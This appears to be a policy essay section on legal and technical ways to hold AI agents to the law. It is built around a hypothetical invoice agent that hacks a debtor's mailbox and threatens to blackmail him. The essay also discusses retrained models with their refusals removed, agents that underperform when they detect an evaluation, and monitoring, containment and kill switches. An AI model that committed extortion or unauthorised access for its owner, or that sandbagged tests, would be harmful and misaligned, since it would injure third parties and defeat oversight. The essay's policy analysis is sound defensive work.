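The mildest enforcement tool uses ordinary negligence law. A legislature could provide that anyone who develops, possesses, deploys or uses an AI henchman automatically breaches the duty of care. The debtor would have to prove that the agent wasn't law-following and that it caused his loss, but he would no longer have to persuade a jury that the provider should have taken precautions that most of its competitors skip. O'Keefe and colleagues think tort law may already partly do this, because an employer can be liable for hiring someone with known dangerous tendencies who could foreseeably hurt people in that job.

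They suggest several stronger versions:

- Developers could owe damages for purely financial losses when their agents act illegally. The debtor needs this, since most of what he lost was money.
- Courts could award punitive damages against a developer that recklessly failed to make its agent law-following.
- Regulators could fine those responsible for a henchman's violation even if it harmed nobody.
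- Congress could let people sue the federal government over its AI henchmen without the usual immunities.

The debtor would have trouble proving what kind of agent he had dealt with, because a single threat could also come from a law-following agent that failed once. He would need evidence of how the agent behaves across thousands of cases, which the provider holds, if anyone collected it. Liability would work much better if providers also had a duty to test their agents. A legislature could also presume that an agent is a henchman once it has committed a core crime, and let the provider prove otherwise.

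*AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reported in October on a related bill from Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat. The bill would make developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents. Such a law might cover the break-in to the debtor's mailbox, but the threat that followed is extortion rather than hacking.

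### A test before deployment

A legislature could instead require an agent to pass a test before deployment. A regulator would choose the test situations and set the pass mark, and an evaluator would run the test. O'Keefe and colleagues are most enthusiastic about testing agents for government roles where a lawless agent could threaten life or liberty. The test for an AI prison warden, for example, could include orders to withhold medicine and opportunities to forge a doctor's note.

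American states could probably adopt such a test for their own prisons even if Congress overrides other state AI laws. The Policing Project's *Unpacking the New Federal AI Policy* notes that the White House's December 2025 executive order and March 2026 policy framework both leave states free to regulate their own use of AI. Congress could add a political check on federal AI agents. The Institute for Law & AI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* proposes one for the largest deployments, modelled on the Senate's power to confirm senior officials. Senators could ask what a president wants to use the agents for, which a test score doesn't show.

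The cost of testing depends largely on who has to do it. Suppose an agent may commit at most one crime per 10,000 tasks. An evaluator would need about 30,000 varied runs without a crime to be 95 percent confident that the agent meets that standard. At $2 a run, this costs $60,000, which is trivial for a large provider. But if 5,000 firms each had to test their own version, the total would be $300 million.

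A test of the provider's product doesn't cover everything a firm may add, such as a browser and an email account. *Delegation Rights* (2026), a paper on agents that act through their users' online accounts, recommends certifying agents for particular tasks. Permission to summarise messages, for instance, should not automatically include permission to send them. The invoice agent might then be certified to send reminders from the firm's own address, and the firm would lose the benefit of that certification if it also gave the agent a browser.

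Developers would have a strong incentive to train for the test. O'Keefe and colleagues list what to check in any benchmark, including whether its questions resemble real use, whether they have leaked into training data, and whether a developer could game it in some other way. The regulator could keep the questions secret and replace them regularly, but developers would then have to trust a test they couldn't inspect.

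Testing also takes time, and if every model update needs three weeks of it, agencies will run old models with known faults. O'Keefe and colleagues call the risk of slowing government adoption perhaps the most significant objection to their proposal. They are optimistic that good design can solve this problem, but haven't yet worked out how.

They are much less certain about private agents, where a required test raises the same objections as licensing in general. Some bills in Congress take smaller steps. Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the Stop Rogue AI Act would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, to publish standards and best practices for securing agents. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) reports that Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act would require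 secure testing of advanced models before deployment. Either bill could accommodate a test of lawfulness. Such a test would differ from a security test, because an agent can be perfectly secure against outsiders and still blackmail a debtor for its owner.

### Published reports

A cheaper option is to make developers publish which laws they tell their agents to follow and how reliably the agents do so. The disclosure for the invoice agent might state that its developer instructs it to obey the laws on extortion and unauthorised access, and that it accessed a stranger's account without permission in 3 of 10,000 debt-collection tests. Customers could compare that figure with those of competitors, insurers could use it to set premiums, and the debtor's lawyer could use it to show that the provider knew about the danger.

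A firm that wanted an agent to break the law for it could also use published scores to choose the lowest-scoring one, so there is good reason to combine publication with a minimum standard. Developers would also prefer to report tests that their agents pass, but a common test would deal with that.

### Cancelling what the agent obtained

The law can also take away what a wrongdoer gains. A person can already cancel a contract if the other side obtained it through fraud or a material misrepresentation. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest extending this right to disadvantageous contracts that an AI henchman persuades a human to sign.

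Suppose the debtor responds to the threat by signing an agreement to pay $50,000 in instalments. Even without the proposed rule, he could probably cancel it because the firm's agent coerced him, but a court might first have to decide whether software can coerce anyone. Under the rule, he would only need to show that he had dealt with a henchman and that the deal was bad for him. He wouldn't need to collect any money from the firm, so cancelling the agreement would help him even if the firm had no assets. He would still owe the original $40,000, because that debt is genuine.

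Courts could treat official decisions the same way. American courts already set aside agency actions that are arbitrary or unlawful, and O'Keefe and colleagues would apply this to directives that AI henchmen issue or substantially shape. Australia's Robodebt scheme shows the limits of this remedy. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites it as a documented case of automated decisions causing large-scale harm without adequate legal control. The scheme demanded repayments from welfare recipients, many of whom owed nothing. The government eventually refunded the money, but by then some people had spent years under pressure to pay.

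Cancellation can also hurt people who did nothing wrong. If a corrupt official's agent grants a building permit and a family later buys the house built under it, cancelling the permit harms the family. Courts would need an exception for such cases. They would also face many weak claims, because anyone who regretted a deal with an agent would have a reason to call the agent a henchman.

### Agent identifiers

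An agent identifier is a digital credential that an agent shows to the systems it deals with, like a number plate. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that it could also certify that the agent achieved a minimum score on a test of lawfulness. Government agents could then refuse to deal with agents without this certification. A firm with an uncertified agent might have to file its tax returns by hand, which would give it a reason to switch to a certified one without anyone prosecuting it.

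Much of the technology exists. Blycha and colleagues note that current protocols can establish that an agent exists and has technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it.

Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, introduced in July 2026, would create a registration system for agents that act for consumers on large online platforms. It is mainly a competition bill, and would force these platforms to admit other companies' agents. In return, the agents' providers would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. In the June discussion draft, *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), independent bodies could certify agents, and the FTC would presume that a certified agent complies unless somebody showed otherwise. Platforms could turn away agents whose providers hadn't registered, and agents that repeatedly facilitate fraudulent or malicious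 activity.

This makes private companies into enforcers, and some of them have a conflict of interest. A shopping platform that sells its own agent has an incentive to find a rival's agent unsafe. To guard against this, the draft requires a platform that excludes an agent under its own security standards to explain why, report the decision to the FTC, and give the provider time to fix the problem. The provider can appeal, and the reports are public. Any law that lets companies exclude agents for failing to follow the law would need similar protections, since an accusation of crime is more damaging than one of poor security.

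Identifiers would not have stopped the break-in to the debtor's mailbox. The agent typed his password into the ordinary login page, so the mail service treated the login as his. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the AI AGENT Act does not address agents that control a browser and act as the user. An identifier works only if the agent shows it or the service can recognise an agent that doesn't show one.

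### Limits in hardware

The most capable AI systems run on specialised chips, which are harder to copy than software. Few companies make these chips, and data centres hold them in large numbers, so a government can find and count them. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest building chips that will not run an agent unless an official or private body has certified it as law-following. They compare this to the iPhone, whose hardware lets Apple control which apps people can install. Congress could start by requiring federal agencies to run their agents only on such chips.

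A chip could check whether an AI system has a certificate, but not whether an email the system writes is blackmail, so this control would work only as well as the test used to issue the certificate. Existing chips would also stay in use for years, and a model small enough to run on a laptop can write a threatening email. The larger danger is political, because whoever issued the certificates would decide which AI systems anyone could run. A government that wanted obedient agents could refuse to certify any others.

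Hardware can also contain an agent without evaluating its conduct. According to Blycha and colleagues, the chipmaker Nvidia launched a platform in September 2026 that confines each agent to an isolated environment and can use separate hardware to quarantine any agent that tries to leave. The AI Kill Switch Act, which two members of Congress introduced in July, takes a similar approach. It would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). Using that ability could prevent an agent from committing another crime, but only if someone noticed the first.

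### Checking each act as it happens

In 2026, Blycha and colleagues proposed the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), which would build legal checks into the systems through which agents act.

1. An independent registry records the agent and links it to an identified legal person, such as the firm.
2. The agent receives a "smart legal instrument", a legal document with terms that software can check. It sets out what the agent may do, and can include a clause that brings in the legislation and court decisions in force at the time of each act.
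3. When the agent tries to do something, the system checks the act against the instrument and can block it.
4. The system keeps a record, and can revoke the agent's authority altogether.

In the invoice case, the instrument might allow the agent to log in only to accounts that belong to the firm. Software can check such a rule mechanically, and the rule would have stopped the break-in. The threat is harder to catch because the system has to distinguish "pay or we will sue" from "pay or your wife will see these letters". That requires a judgement about meaning, which the checker could get wrong just as the agent could. A second check still helps. If the agent attempts a threat in one case in 100, the checker misses one threat in 20, and their errors are independent, only one case in 2,000 ends in a threat. Their errors may not be independent if both run on the same model.

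AULA's main attraction is that it doesn't rely on the agent's willingness to obey, so it could restrain even a henchman, but only if the agent has no other way to act. Blycha and colleagues list participants outside the framework as one of its limits and practical testing as an open question. A firm that wanted to blackmail its debtors would not connect its agent to the system unless banks, mail services and other businesses refused to deal with unregistered agents. AULA would therefore need the same widespread cooperation as agent identifiers, along with a great deal of new infrastructure.

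### A minimal version

A legislature could start much smaller by adding a test to its existing rules. A revision of the EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI, could require a lawlessness test for every model that a provider offers for use in agents, not only where the provider sees a link to systemic risk.

The code's general standards for evaluations would suit such a test. Results must be reproducible and informative about behaviour outside the test, which a provider can show by documenting how the test differs from real use. Under the code, a model is deceptive if it detects an evaluation and deliberately underperforms. The revision would also have to widen the code's rule on publication.

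In the United States, a state or Congress could add one sentence to the law on safety frameworks: "A large frontier developer shall state which laws its models are designed to follow when acting as agents, how it tests this, and what the tests found." In California, the developer would then have to follow what it wrote, because SB 53 already requires large developers to comply with their frameworks. The sentence would have to cover ordinary crimes as well as catastrophic risks, or the $40,000 threat would again fall outside it. Where the law provides for outside audits, as Illinois's SB 315 does, auditors could check the reported test results. ML Strategies calls SB 315 the first state requirement for yearly independent audits of frontier models.

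Before releasing the model behind the invoice agent, the developer would have had to test it on jobs such as collecting debts when it has access to a leaked password. Suppose the developer found a break-in rate of one in 1,000 and cut it to one in 20,000 through further training. A firm with 10,000 invoices a year could then expect one break-in every two years instead of ten a year. In the variant, an agent that passed the test would probably refuse the order, and the firm would have to look for another agent. The firm might find one built on a model too small for these rules to cover, or on a model that somebody had altered.

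### Retrained models and foreign agents

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers that training produces, so anyone can run the model and retrain it to stop refusing requests. The EU code lists a model's vulnerability to the removal of its safeguards as another possible source of risk, but developers cannot recall copies that people have downloaded.

A legislature could hold the original developer responsible for every altered copy, but that would probably end the publication of capable models. It would be fairer to treat whoever retrains the model as the developer of the new version. A firm that removed its agent's refusals would then take on a developer's duties. Removing them would also be excellent evidence of the firm's intent, which would help a prosecutor in the variant. Warner's draft does something similar for registration by treating people who run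 their own agent as its provider.

None of this stops a criminal from downloading a copy that someone else has already altered. The ban on possession would cover this, but the police can't search every laptop, and O'Keefe and colleagues warn that strict limits on who may possess powerful agents could also create risks. Law-following rules will therefore do less against determined criminals than against firms that prefer not to know how they get their money. Those firms will usually use whatever agent comes with their accounting software, so it matters a lot whether that agent refuses to commit crimes.

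A provider could also move to a country without such rules. But a legislature can regulate every agent sold or used within its borders, and a firm with an office and a bank account in California can't easily escape Californian law by renting an agent from abroad. A debt collector with no assets in California is much harder to reach. Countries could agree to recognise each other's tests, which would be easier if the list of covered laws were short, since most countries already prohibit extortion but few agree about data protection.

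### Fiduciary duties as a simpler route

Some scholars would rather make AI agents, or the companies that provide them, fiduciaries for their users. Courts have applied fiduciary law to lawyers and trustees for centuries, so a legislature wouldn't have to write a list of covered offences. O'Keefe and colleagues report that participants at the 2025 workshop overwhelmingly agreed that chatbots meet the traditional conditions for fiduciary duties.

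The AI AGENT Act takes this route. Senator Mark Warner (2026) argues in a summary of the draft that an agent with access to a user's email and credit cards "must behave in fiduciary-like manner to protect users". The draft forbids an agent from benefiting itself at the user's expense or causing the user foreseeable harm, and users cannot waive these duties. These rules would help the shopper whose agent paid $450 for an item available at $425.

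It does much less for the debtor, because the user is the firm. A loyal agent might refuse to blackmail him because doing so would expose the firm to prosecution, but that reason weakens as the chance of being caught falls. The draft also requires an agent to keep records of its actions but lets the user tell it to delete them, which would help a firm hide wrongdoing. The draft's duty to act with ordinary prudence is more promising, since a prudent person doesn't blackmail people, but the surrounding duties all protect the user.

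Some workshop participants would extend the agent's loyalty to more people, perhaps including the general public. The agent would then owe loyalty to the debtor too, and would have to weigh his privacy against the firm's $40,000 without a rule for deciding which matters more. Criminal law already provides such a rule for blackmail. A legislature could still impose fiduciary duties alongside law-following ones, because a firm also needs protection from an agent that secretly works for someone else.
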